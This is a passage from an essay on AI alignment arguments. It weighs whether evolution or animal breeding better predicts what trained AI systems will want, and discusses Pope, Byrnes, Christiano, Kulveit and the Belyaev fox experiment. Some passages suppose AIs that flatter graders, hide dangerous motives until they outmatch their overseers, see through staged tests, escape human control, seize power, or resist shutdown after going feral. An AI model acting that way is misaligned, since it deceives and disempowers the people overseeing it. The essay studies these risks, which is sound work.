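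## Objection: training resembles learning within a lifetime more than evolution

Another objection to the analogy is that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Selection changed genomes, and each genome built a brain that then learned for itself. Gradient descent directly changes the network that developers will use. If training a network is more like a child growing up than a species evolving, the gap between fitness and human desires may be weak evidence about what an AI will want.

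Selection and gradient descent are mathematically similar, and this objection doesn't deny that they work in similar ways.

### Two equations

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes several traits at once. It extends the breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use to predict the results of breeding. If z̄ is the list of a population's average traits and W̄ is its average fitness, the change in one generation is

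Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

The gradient ∇ ln W̄ shows how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with each trait. G is a table showing how much the traits vary for genetic reasons, and how far they vary together. In gradient descent, the change in a network's parameters θ in one step is

Δθ = −η ∇L,

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, whereas selection raises fitness. In both equations, a slope times a multiplier gives the step.

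The multipliers differ because the learning rate is a single number, while G can link one trait to another. Suppose body length has a genetic variance of 2, leg length has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 1. The slope is 0.1 for body length and −0.05 for leg length, so selection favours longer bodies and shorter legs. Body length then changes by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, and leg length changes by 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. With the same slopes, plain gradient descent would shorten legs. Selection favours shorter legs too, but they get longer because many of the genes that lengthen bodies also lengthen legs.

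Frank, an evolutionary biologist, fits both processes into a more general equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step as G does in Lande's equation, b covers additions such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. The equation also covers Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs from evidence. Bayesian updating need not produce anything with goals, so the equation can't explain why selection produced creatures with goals of their own.

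### Sourbut's proof

Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, tried to state exactly when selection and gradient descent coincide. In his simplest model, a parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers, like a network's parameters. The parent splits into a perfect copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. If it is the mutant, the genome has taken a step. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent never falls as its fitness advantage grows.

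If mutations are tiny, a mutant's advantage depends only on how far its mutation moves it up or down the slope of fitness. Mutants that move uphill spread more often than those that move downhill. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so sideways movements cancel out and the average step points straight up the slope.

In a simplified case with two numbers, suppose fitness rises by 1 for each unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second. Each mutation raises or lowers one of the numbers by 0.1, and a mutant wins with probability 0.5 plus its gain in fitness.

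| Mutation | Chance of winning | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| First number up | 0.6 | 30% |
| First number down | 0.4 | 20% |
| Second number up | 0.5 | 25% |
| Second number down | 0.5 | 25% |

On average, each step raises the first number by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. Gradient descent would move in the same direction, although fewer than a third of the individual steps do. If the genome had a million numbers and only the first mattered, the average gain per step would fall to 0.00000002. Gradient descent calculates the slope for every parameter, so it doesn't waste steps like this.

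A similar result holds for neural networks. If a single network's weights mutate at random, and each mutation is kept with a probability that depends on the loss, the path of the weights approaches gradient descent with random noise as the mutations get smaller.

Sourbut's proof depends on six assumptions, none of which is entirely true of real organisms. He also considers what happens when each one fails.

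| Assumption | In nature | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Fitness depends on the surroundings and on other organisms | The slope keeps changing, as it does for a program that trains against itself |
| The genome is continuous | DNA is a sequence of four letters | There is no exact slope, only differences between similar genomes |
| Mutations are symmetric | Some mutations are likelier than others | The average step is biased |
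| Mutations are infinitesimal | They are small | Steps follow the slope only approximately |
| There is one parent at a time | Many mutations spread at once | The result survives if each mutation spreads or vanishes before the next arises |
| Genes never mix | Sex recombines them | The simple proof no longer applies |

Mixing genes can make the result hold in a large population. If genes mix throughout the population, each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, whatever genome it first appeared in. Sourbut sketches a proof that the mutations that spread then add up to a step along the slope. He still has to assume that fitness is fixed, that mutations are infinitesimal, and that the population never splits into separate species.

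The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected to calling this an equivalence. In machine learning, "stochastic gradient descent" usually means estimating the slope from a random batch of examples, so the noise comes from which examples are picked. Suppose half the examples push two parameters up by 1 and the other half push both down by 1. The average slope is zero, but most batches contain more of one kind, so the two parameters rise or fall together. In Sourbut's model, only the average slope affects which mutants win, so a mutant with one parameter raised and the other lowered does as well as one with both raised.

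He also objected that the step sizes don't match. In plain gradient descent, doubling the slope doubles the step, but in Sourbut's model the relationship depends on how the chance of winning rises with fitness. More broadly, he argued that the test is too easy to pass. Mutations have no preferred direction, so only the slope could give the steps a direction, and almost any method that tries nearby points and favours the better ones would also count as gradient descent.

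Sourbut replied that varied environments could serve as batches, since each season tests organisms on a sample of the conditions they might face. He considers step size minor, because the methods developers use in practice adjust it in many different ways.

Neither of them claims that the proof shows what a trained system will want. Sourbut concludes from it only that selecting for an outcome need not produce creatures that want the outcome, and he never thought this needed a proof. The mathematics is the same whether the numbers describe a genome, a network or the shape of a bridge. Sourbut also says that his models omit learning within a lifetime, among other things. He notes that much of the intelligence in nature develops after birth, which makes a genome more like the settings and rewards of a training run than like a finished network.

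### What the genome specifies

Critics of the argument from evolution base their objection on this omission. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a short version in reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). He thinks it is basically correct that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, by searching for a good brain layout and reward function.

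On this view, selection affects human desires only indirectly, through the reward circuits in Pope's account of ice cream. If a forager learned something that reduced her fitness, selection could not correct the mistake during her lifetime. She would have fewer descendants, and they would not inherit what she had learned.

Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage. If a network gives a bad answer in training, the next update can make that answer less likely. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that the gap between fitness and human values was easy to predict from evolution's two levels, because the circuits that train a brain make no reference to fitness. He does not think AI training has anything comparable.

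The sizes of the genome and the brain give the objection some support. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of their strengths would need about 16,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. Most of the details therefore have to come from growth and experience.

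But a short set of instructions can produce a specific result. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, point out that the wiring of fruit fly brains is very similar from one fly to the next, and that much of it is under genetic control. A desire may also need far less information than a whole brain. For example, connecting the taste of sugar to a reward circuit affects every meal but takes few instructions.

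The disagreement is therefore about how much those instructions determine what adults want. Byrnes notes that some evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, give less weight to learning than he does, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If the genome specifies many human motives in detail, then selection shaped those motives fairly directly, and the comparison with gradient descent is stronger.

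### Networks that evolve and learn

Midler and Vazquez used small networks to test what difference the second level makes. They trained some networks by gradient descent and evolved others with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of networks and makes the next generation by adding random changes to the weights of the best ones. In a third method, which combined the two, each network first learned by gradient descent, and its score after learning determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the weights their parent had *before* it learned, plus random changes.

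The first task was to keep a pole upright on a moving platform for 1,000 time steps. The networks trained by gradient descent and those evolved by the genetic algorithm always succeeded. After 2,000 generations, the combined method produced a network that kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained network. Yet its choices between left and right agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

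In the second task, networks learned which attributes belong to which items in a set of plants and animals. With both gradient descent and the genetic algorithm, the networks learned broad categories, such as plants and animals, before finer ones. With the combined method, the loss stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But the resulting network then learned the task by gradient descent in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

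The combined method had therefore selected networks that could not yet do the task but learned quickly. This supports the critics, because selecting networks for their ability to learn gave a very different result from training them to do the task. The choice between random mutation and gradient descent mattered less. When either method acted on the network directly, the network mastered both tasks, although the two methods produced pole-balancing networks that chose somewhat different actions.

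The evidence is limited. The journal eLife published the study as a preprint with reviews, and its editors called the evidence "incomplete" and were unsure how much the models differ from earlier ones. The experiment also had as many inherited weights as weights that learned, so it did not reproduce the small size of the human genome. Midler and Vazquez measured performance and speed of learning, not what a network pursues when its circumstances change.

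### Evolution as the programmer

Byrnes accepts this objection but still expects AI systems to want strange things. He replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev, who worked on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted humans to have high fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and innate rewards, so that injury hurt and sweet food was rewarding, especially when they were hungry. She tested her design there, adjusted it, and then left it alone for 100,000 years.

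The results of human evolution would have been hard to predict. Some people came to care intensely about tattoos, or about the position of Jupiter. Evolution favored exploration because it helped people get to know their surroundings, and now people explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. People also alter the traits they evolved. Some take Ozempic because they dislike their appetite, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works.

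In this mapping, Ev corresponds to the AI's programmers, human learning to training, and adults to trained systems. The 100,000 years without supervision correspond to a time when AI systems act on their own and invent new technologies. Byrnes concludes that programmers should expect surprises even if they design every reward carefully.

Pope rejects attempts to defend the analogy by putting programmers in evolution's place. He argues that the causes that lead programmers to choose a learning method have almost nothing in common with those that shaped the brain. But Byrnes's story could still hold if the causes differ, because it requires only that someone chooses the rewards and can't foresee everything a capable learner will do with them.

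The story is a weaker analogy when it comes to supervision. Ev never returned to check on her humans, while programmers can watch a system for as long as they keep control of it. Byrnes is also describing AI that keeps learning and acting by itself for a long time, which he thinks will eventually exist, for better or worse. His story applies much less to a system that people retrain every few months.

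### Evolution as gradient descent

Buckman proposes almost the opposite analogy in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from the text in its prompt without changing its parameters.

He starts with how training differs from human learning. Pre-training uses far more text than any person ever reads. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but gradient descent needs many examples to teach a network the same skill. Networks also often lose one skill abruptly when they learn another, while human skills tend to fade slowly. These differences shrink if training corresponds to the billions of years in which evolution encoded ancestors' experience in DNA. On this view, a trained model can adapt to a few examples in its prompt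 much as a person learns from a few examples in life.

Buckman acknowledges two weaknesses. Large language models already have more parameters than the human genome has letters, and a model is far more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby is at birth. A network with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 2,600 times as much space as the genome. By this measure, a network is closer to an adult brain than to a set of inherited instructions. One reader replied that networks have so many parameters because dense layers make them easier to train, and that the part of a network that produces its behavior is probably much smaller.

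The analogy with evolution may become more apt as models reason at length before they answer. A commenter asked Pope whether this trend towards long chains of thought should make evolution look like a better analogy again. Gradient descent now shapes a system that does much of its problem-solving after training, as selection shaped brains that worked things out for themselves. But developers also score those chains of thought in training, at least by their final answers, so the model's reasoning is more supervised than a forager's was.

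### How closely training constrains the result

A narrower question is whether the extra control from gradient descent is enough to determine a system's goals. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, two characters debate this. Doomimir defends the argument from evolution, and Simplicia wants evidence from AI itself.

Simplicia argues that evolution provided very sparse feedback. The only signal was which alleles spread, with no information about which were good, so it isn't surprising that humans acquired a jumble of drives instead of a pure desire to copy their DNA. AI developers, however, can supply as much feedback as they like. In pre-training, a thousand-word passage provides more than a thousand corrections, each for a particular prediction. She thinks the simplest network that fits billions of such examples may really be just a text predictor, which is what it was trained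 to be.

Doomimir accepts that this can work. If someone searched for the shortest program that did a kind of arithmetic correctly for all numbers up to an enormous limit, he would expect the program to work beyond the limit too. But he says this is specific to that search and task and doesn't show that an AI will want what the people who assembled its training examples hoped. He also points out that developers follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, and that a model they have optimised to seem good will naturally seem good.

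Simplicia replies that developers usually apply reinforcement learning in moderation. They often penalize the model for outputs to which the pre-trained model assigns too low a probability, which makes it harder for the model to find a bizarre way to earn reward. She doesn't see why a little reinforcement learning would make a model dangerous if most of its abilities come from imitating human text.

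Her argument is strongest for pre-training and weaker for long tasks where feedback is again sparse, such as when a model works for hours on a program and receives a single score at the end for whether the program runs. Dense feedback also constrains only the behaviour that the examples cover. Scoring every step of the mouse's run would still not show whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner if the cheese was always in the corner.

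The characters end up disagreeing about how precise the result needs to be. Doomimir thinks a good future requires an AI's goals to hit a tiny target, so making a model somewhat more humanlike barely helps. Simplicia suspects that an approximate success would keep much of the value. Evolution can't settle this, since it provides no evidence about how good an approximation to human values would be.

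### Culture and the sharp left turn

The two levels of human learning also matter for Soares's sharp left turn, since he expects AI capabilities to leap as human capabilities did. Pope argues that AI development lacks what caused the human leap.

Pope says that in most animals, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when the generation dies. Only changes in the genome carry over. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates for each update by evolution. Human culture then allowed people to pass some of this learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. This speedup didn't require a sudden improvement in human brains, because they had been learning quickly all along.

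According to Pope, an AI developer could repeat this leap for the same reasons only by doing three things:

1. Deliberately creating a learner inside the training process, with an internal training criterion that doesn't mention human values.
2. Giving this learner billions of times more optimising power than the process that shapes it.
3. Letting it run without supervision or limits.

He considers this absurd even for a developer who cares only about capabilities. Researchers have built two-level training methods, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer level, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner-level computation.

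Developers train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation used to train the previous ones. But Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or one-ninth as much as the newest. Keeping everything they had learned would therefore be like adding about 11 per cent to the newest model's computation, which is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold advantage he attributes to culture.

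In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the biology. Animals pass on information outside their genes in many ways. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 per cent of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which could let it copy a great deal of behaviour. Kulveit finds it strange that monkeys never came to pass on more learning, if doing so was such an easy gain.

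Kulveit suggests that culture started a second process of evolution, in which ideas spread. Once people passed ideas on faster than they lost them, this process could lead them to discover fire, language and trade. The leap might then have depended on a particular discovery. He imagines a magical world where a human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Human ancestors in that world might have been able to pass on those bits long before anyone found them.

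One commenter answered that without symbolic language none of the animal channels could carry general knowledge about the world, and that culture begins to grow rapidly only when a generation passes on enough to make up for what is lost through death. A simple model shows how sharp such a threshold could be. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − r) units, which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows without limit. A modest improvement in transmission could thus greatly increase what a culture knows, which supports Pope's position. But language could also have been the discovery that raised r, and Kulveit regards it as the kind of innovation that can arrive suddenly.

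The dates don't fit a single sudden change very well. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and began independently in several places. Another of Kulveit's readers thinks farming is a better candidate for the sharp turn than the origin of the species. The appearance of brains that could pass on knowledge was not enough by itself to set off the rapid growth of technology.

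Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the human leap well enough to rule out the same cause in AI. He also doubts that AI training leaves so little to gain. In 2023, GPT-4 remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. This resembles the loss that Pope describes in animals, whose learning is lost when they die, although the model does keep its pre-training between conversations.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees no reason why a dangerous inner learner would have to be deliberate, or billions of times stronger than the process that shaped it. It might only need to be better at the relevant tasks, and supervision might be present and still fail. For example, fitness still supervises human culture in a sense, since a religious order whose members have no children must keep recruiting. Mowshowitz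 thinks this has not kept culture in line with fitness.

Pope replied that he meant his three conditions to describe only a leap with the same causes as the human one, not every way that AI could go wrong. He accepts that AI progress could speed up greatly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and to leave time for experiments. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble culture. He asks why progress would not accelerate by orders of magnitude if AI systems could do the work of human researchers, faster and in many copies.

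They also disagree about whether human history is a reason to worry about AI. Mowshowitz says he would be less worried if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued fitness, so what actually happened should make him more worried. Pope considers that alternative history almost impossible. If culture was bound to cause a leap, people would have seen one whether or not optimising processes generally tend to produce leaps.

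Suppose someone initially gives a 20 per cent probability to a general tendency that would have made the human leap certain. If Pope is right, the leap was certain even without the tendency, so observing it leaves the probability at 20 per cent. Now suppose this person gives Pope's explanation a 50 per cent chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, the leap had only a 10 per cent chance without the tendency. The leap then had a 55 per cent chance overall without the tendency, and observing it raises the probability of the tendency to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55), or about 31 per cent. Kulveit's doubts are therefore enough to make evolution some evidence for the tendency, but not strong evidence.

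Even that evidence is only about the speed of progress, and a sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail as capabilities grow. Kulveit notes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans, so the human case looks less like a general rule about brains. Pope adds that the techniques developers use to control AI have so far kept working through many changes in how they build it, though Mowshowitz replies that those changes all happened below the level of capability that worries him.

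### What follows under each mapping

The participants assign different roles to evolution and to learning within a lifetime.

| Mapping | Evolution corresponds to | Within-lifetime learning corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Gradient descent | No separate part of training |
| Pope | Nothing in current AI development | Gradient descent |
| Byrnes | The programmers' design work | Training |
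| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |

The weak version of the argument holds under all four. Learning within a lifetime can also go wrong when circumstances change. For example, someone who grew up hungry may keep hoarding food after becoming rich. Someone who adopts Pope's mapping can therefore still expect trained systems to carry old habits into new situations.

Pope's mapping weakens the strong version most, because it removes that version's main example. No person's brain ever received a reward for fitness itself, so the human case doesn't show what happens when trainers directly reward a learner for what they want. Pope expects learning within a human lifetime to be a better guide to AI than evolution is, though he calls this a very low bar.

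Under Byrnes's mapping, we should still expect surprises, but for a different reason. Programmers could reward exactly what they intended and still fail to foresee how a powerful learner would respond to those rewards in a world it had changed. His mapping supports the strong version only if the surprises are harmful and people stop correcting the system, as Ev did.

Buckman's mapping restores the original pairing, but it moves the danger to when people are using the system. If most of what matters happens after training, a model might acquire aims from its work that gradient descent never directly rewarded or penalised. Good behaviour in short tests would then be weak evidence of how a system would behave after months of work.

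Researchers could test Buckman's mapping against Pope's by taking several differently trained models, giving each of them several long, varied histories of work, and then setting them all the same new task. Gradient descent would look more like a person's upbringing if training explained most of the differences in what the models pursued, but if their histories did, the trained models would look more like newborns with inherited dispositions.

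Testing the objection from levels requires a different experiment, which could extend Midler and Vazquez's work from skills to goals. One group of networks would evolve reward circuits and then learn from them, while another would train directly on the selection criterion. Both would then move to an environment where the old proxies no longer matched that criterion. If only the evolved learners stopped pursuing the criterion, the human case would be weak evidence about AI training. If the directly trained networks stopped pursuing it just as often, the extra level would not explain the human case, and Yudkowsky's comparison would be stronger than his critics allow.

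## Objection: developers choose what they reward, as breeders do

AI developers choose what training rewards, inspect the results and change course, whereas nobody guided the evolution of early humans in this way. This difference holds whether training is more like a species evolving or a child growing up. Some critics of the argument from evolution therefore prefer to compare training with selective breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce and have often got roughly what they wanted.

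### The case for breeding

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He says animal breeding would be a better analogy, and that it suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

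Christiano imagines breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, the willingness to let others correct you or switch you off. He thinks the descendants would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of current human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that the programme would break down only far beyond current human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully. This is a brief thought experiment, and he cites no actual breeding programme. He still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity.

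Others add that a breeder controls the animals' surroundings as well as their mating, much as developers choose the text for pre-training and the tasks and rewards for post-training. When people turned wolves into dogs, they favoured animals that behaved well around humans. On this view, judging training by whether humans pursue genetic fitness is as odd as judging dogs by how hard they try to spread their genes. We should instead ask how closely bred animals match what their breeders selected for.

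The breeding comparison also captures developers' control over what they reward, which the comparison with a human childhood leaves out because parents can't redesign the reward circuits that sometimes make bullying or cheating feel good to a child. Developers can reward conduct that no natural environment would favour, much as breeders selected for dogs small enough to fit in a teacup.

Developers can also look for proxies and train against them. If they suspect that the mouse in the maze is running to the corner rather than to the cheese, they can move the cheese. If they do this in one training maze in ten, and the mouse loses at least 0.5 of the reward in each of those, its average loss is at least 0.05. That is 50 times the error of 0.001 allowed in the earlier example, so the mouse would no longer pass training. The philosopher Will MacAskill adds that developers can test a system in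 situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it not to want power, whereas evolution often rewarded that desire.

One commenter on Christiano's post expects that humans bred for friendliness would want to become even friendlier. Altruistic people often regard altruism as a virtue and try to have more of it. If the commenter is right, the bred humans would pursue what their breeders selected for in a way that ordinary people do not pursue fitness. But people don't endorse all their strong dispositions. Byrnes's Ozempic users, for example, want to weaken their appetite.

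### The farm foxes

The best-known experiment in breeding for friendliness began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to reproduce domestication in silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. He thought domestication depended on selection for tameness.

According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from nearby fur farms. Foxes could become parents only if they reacted to a human experimenter in a friendly way, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females became parents in each generation, or one fox in eight if the sexes were equally common.

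The breeder's equation shows how quickly such strict selection can work. The change in one generation equals the parents' advantage over the average multiplied by the trait's heritability, the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 per cent of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20 per cent of females about 1.40, so the parents' average advantage is 1.73. If heritability were 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, the next generation would be about 0.52 standard deviations tamer. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox more than five standard deviations tamer than the average founder, and probably tamer than any of the 130 founders.

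The real foxes also changed fast. Most of the original population responded to human contact with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that several generations later, the foxes willingly approached people. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the present tame population, about 300 breeding animals, as playful and as eager for human contact as puppies.

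The breeders selected only for behaviour, but the foxes' bodies changed too. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the foxes developed shorter legs and snouts, floppy ears, curly tails and new coat patterns. They mated more often and less seasonally, and their hormonal stress system became less active. Selection for tameness may have changed these other traits because the same genes affect both, just as selection for longer bodies also lengthened legs in the example of Lande's equation.

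Later work has cast doubt on parts of this story by showing that Belyaev did not start with wild animals. *Fear and Foxes* recounts how historical research and DNA evidence traced the Russian foxes to Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had already kept foxes that had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity. *Being a Dog* goes further, saying that the Canadian foxes had been selected for docility for more than 50 generations.

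Biologists also dispute the claim that selection for tameness caused the bodily changes. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that domestic animals supposedly share, problematic. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the syndrome to disrupted reproduction instead.

These criticisms don't change the main result, that the foxes became much friendlier when people selected for friendliness. The speed of the change does suggest that the founders already had the necessary genes. This may make the foxes *more* like language models, because a pre-trained model has already learned to imitate friendly people, along with many other kinds, before developers start to reward friendliness. But the experiment tested how foxes reacted to people who had complete power over them, so it provides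 no evidence about what a friendly fox would do if it became more powerful than its keepers.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs have a much longer history with people, who domesticated them from grey wolves at least 15,000 years ago, but this was not a controlled experiment. Defenders of the breeding comparison point out that dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Dogs also respond to human faces by releasing oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression.

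However, pet dogs and wild wolves live very different lives as well as having different genes. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* explains that comparing them cannot separate the two causes, so the study used foxes in controlled conditions. Upbringing can account for some abilities that people might credit to breeding. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that animals do not need to be domesticated to make sophisticated use of human signals. Wolves raised among people can do it, and so can some dolphins and seals after years of close contact.

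This uncertainty matters less for AI than for biology, because developers control the equivalents of both selection and upbringing. A more serious limitation is that breeding has only partly worked. Some dogs still bite people after thousands of generations. People usually survive these bites, but the same failure rate might be unacceptable in an AI with much more power than a dog.

### Representing what developers want

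Breeding shares one limit with natural selection. Dogs aren't born with a concept of the ideal companion, just as early humans had no concept of fitness, so breeders can only favour dogs whose existing motives make them behave well. But a language model can describe what people would want from a better dog, and it can also represent what its own developers want. The AI company Anthropic, for instance, trains its model Claude on a written constitution of principles for its conduct.

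Training might then only have to connect a concept the model already has to its behaviour. For example, when a user in distress expresses an irrational belief, a well-trained model can recognise the belief as irrational and therefore question it gently. Other models tell the user that the belief is true. Defenders of the breeding comparison blame this failure on developers who also rewarded models for making conversations enjoyable. They compare this to breeders selecting for the wrong trait.

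Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that a system can understand friendliness without becoming friendly also applies here. A pre-trained model can write as a kind character or a cruel one, and it could still do both if it had memorised its constitution.

Christiano partly agrees. He thinks a system will learn an accurate model of the world more reliably than it will learn to be nice. Even if it trained only on examples of what a person would do when trying to be nice, he expects it would eventually be more likely to imitate the process that produced the examples than to be nice. Real examples also contain mistakes. Suppose human graders prefer a helpful answer in 95 cases out of 100 and flattery in the other five. A model that always gives the helpful answer wins their approval 95 times, while one that perfectly predicts which answer they will prefer, and gives it, wins their approval all 100 times.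 Training will favour the second model, although both understand helpfulness.

A related dispute is whether training can select directly for the right motive. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued that strong selection for creatures that explicitly cared about fitness would presumably have produced them. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that reinforcement learning doesn't select for beliefs either, because it rewards behaviour. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he meant selection by people who check whether a system is really aligned, much as a breeder might. These people could favour the right motive if they can detect it.

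Training can therefore draw on a model's knowledge to instill the intended goal, but it could also instill another goal the model understands, such as pleasing the graders. Human evolution is a poor guide to which goal training will instill, because our ancestors had no concept of what they were being selected for.

### Traits that breeders overlook

Harms accepts that an intelligent designer helps, since it can check the results, anticipate problems and adapt. He mainly doubts how well developers can anticipate problems. Evolution could not prepare humans for condoms, and he isn't confident that developers can prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet. He imagines a person's digital copy who alters herself until all she wants is to make money as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being. Sufficiently varied training might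 generalise to her case, but he does not see AI companies trying to train for such situations.

A MIRI staff member, speaking for himself, gave another reason to distrust the comparison with breeders. Dog breeders start with an animal whose basic drives people already know, and they change it a little at a time. An AI could differ from what its developers expect in many more ways. He compared this to tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily distinguish orange from green. There was no selection pressure to hide them from animals with better colour vision. Developers may likewise have blind spots, and an AI could develop dangerous traits there without losing reward. Even dog breeders get unwelcome side effects, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs.

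A critic replied, much as Simplicia did, that billions of training examples constrain a network far more tightly than a breeder can constrain a dog. Nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. He added that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so a trait that developers don't check won't vary at random. The staff member thought this tendency was real but not strong enough to solve the problem. A colleague of his asked why the simplest solution that fits the training data should also be a safe one.

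An AI may not need familiar drives to behave safely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs with strange drives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even outside their training distribution. Strange drives might also generalise well enough. However, the essay describes relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such drives to turn down opportunities for power as extremely dangerous.

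A very capable dog could be dangerous even if breeding had worked as intended. It might love its owners and still want ordinary humans replaced by better owners with endless time for walks and games. Breeders could reply that they would raise the dog's intelligence gradually and keep selecting for concern about what people want. But they can select only for what they approve of. Harms points out that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own feedback, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

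### When the breeding comparison breaks down

The disagreement depends largely on whether breeders can detect a bad motive before it becomes dangerous. Suppose one dog in ten would turn on its owner, but only if the dog were the stronger of the two. If the owner is stronger in every test, all the dogs pass, and one in ten is still dangerous after any number of tests. Suppose instead that each test has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous dog, regardless of how it did on earlier tests, and the breeder removes every dog that fails. After ten tests, only about 1.2 per cent of the remaining dogs are dangerous. Weak tests can therefore greatly reduce the risk, as long as they don't all miss the same dangerous dogs.

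One defender of the original analogy argues that the important change comes when an AI gains a vast range of new options, including taking control, and that developers can't meaningfully test beforehand how it would act then. They could increase its power step by step, but he compares that to giving a rebellious general one battalion at a time. They could also stage a fake opportunity to seize power, but a capable system might not believe it, and its response would then reveal little about what it would do with real power.

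Christiano doubts that AI will have to make such a leap. He expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases. He also thinks researchers can study in advance whether a system behaves well only to deceive them. Other supporters of the breeding comparison suggest that AI systems nearly as capable as the one in training could help inspect it, so its overseers need not be much less intelligent than the system itself.

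Hostile systems at roughly human levels of ability would count against Christiano's view if developers had carefully selected for friendliness and kept testing for it. A failure far above that level would not contradict him, because he expects the process to break down eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the breakdown when an AI first becomes able to escape human control. Systems that stayed friendly and corrigible after gaining real opportunities to take power would count against their view. But that test is very dangerous to run, and a failure could leave nobody able to learn from it.

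The comparison with breeding can also fail if humans stop doing the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI systems selfish. They argue that evolution becomes less like natural selection as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that companies in a competitive market may still choose AIs for docility and obedience, as breeders choose animals. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Selection would then favour whatever helped the AIs survive, including resistance to being switched off, even if developers had bred them to accept shutdown.

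## Whether trained agents come to pursue their reward

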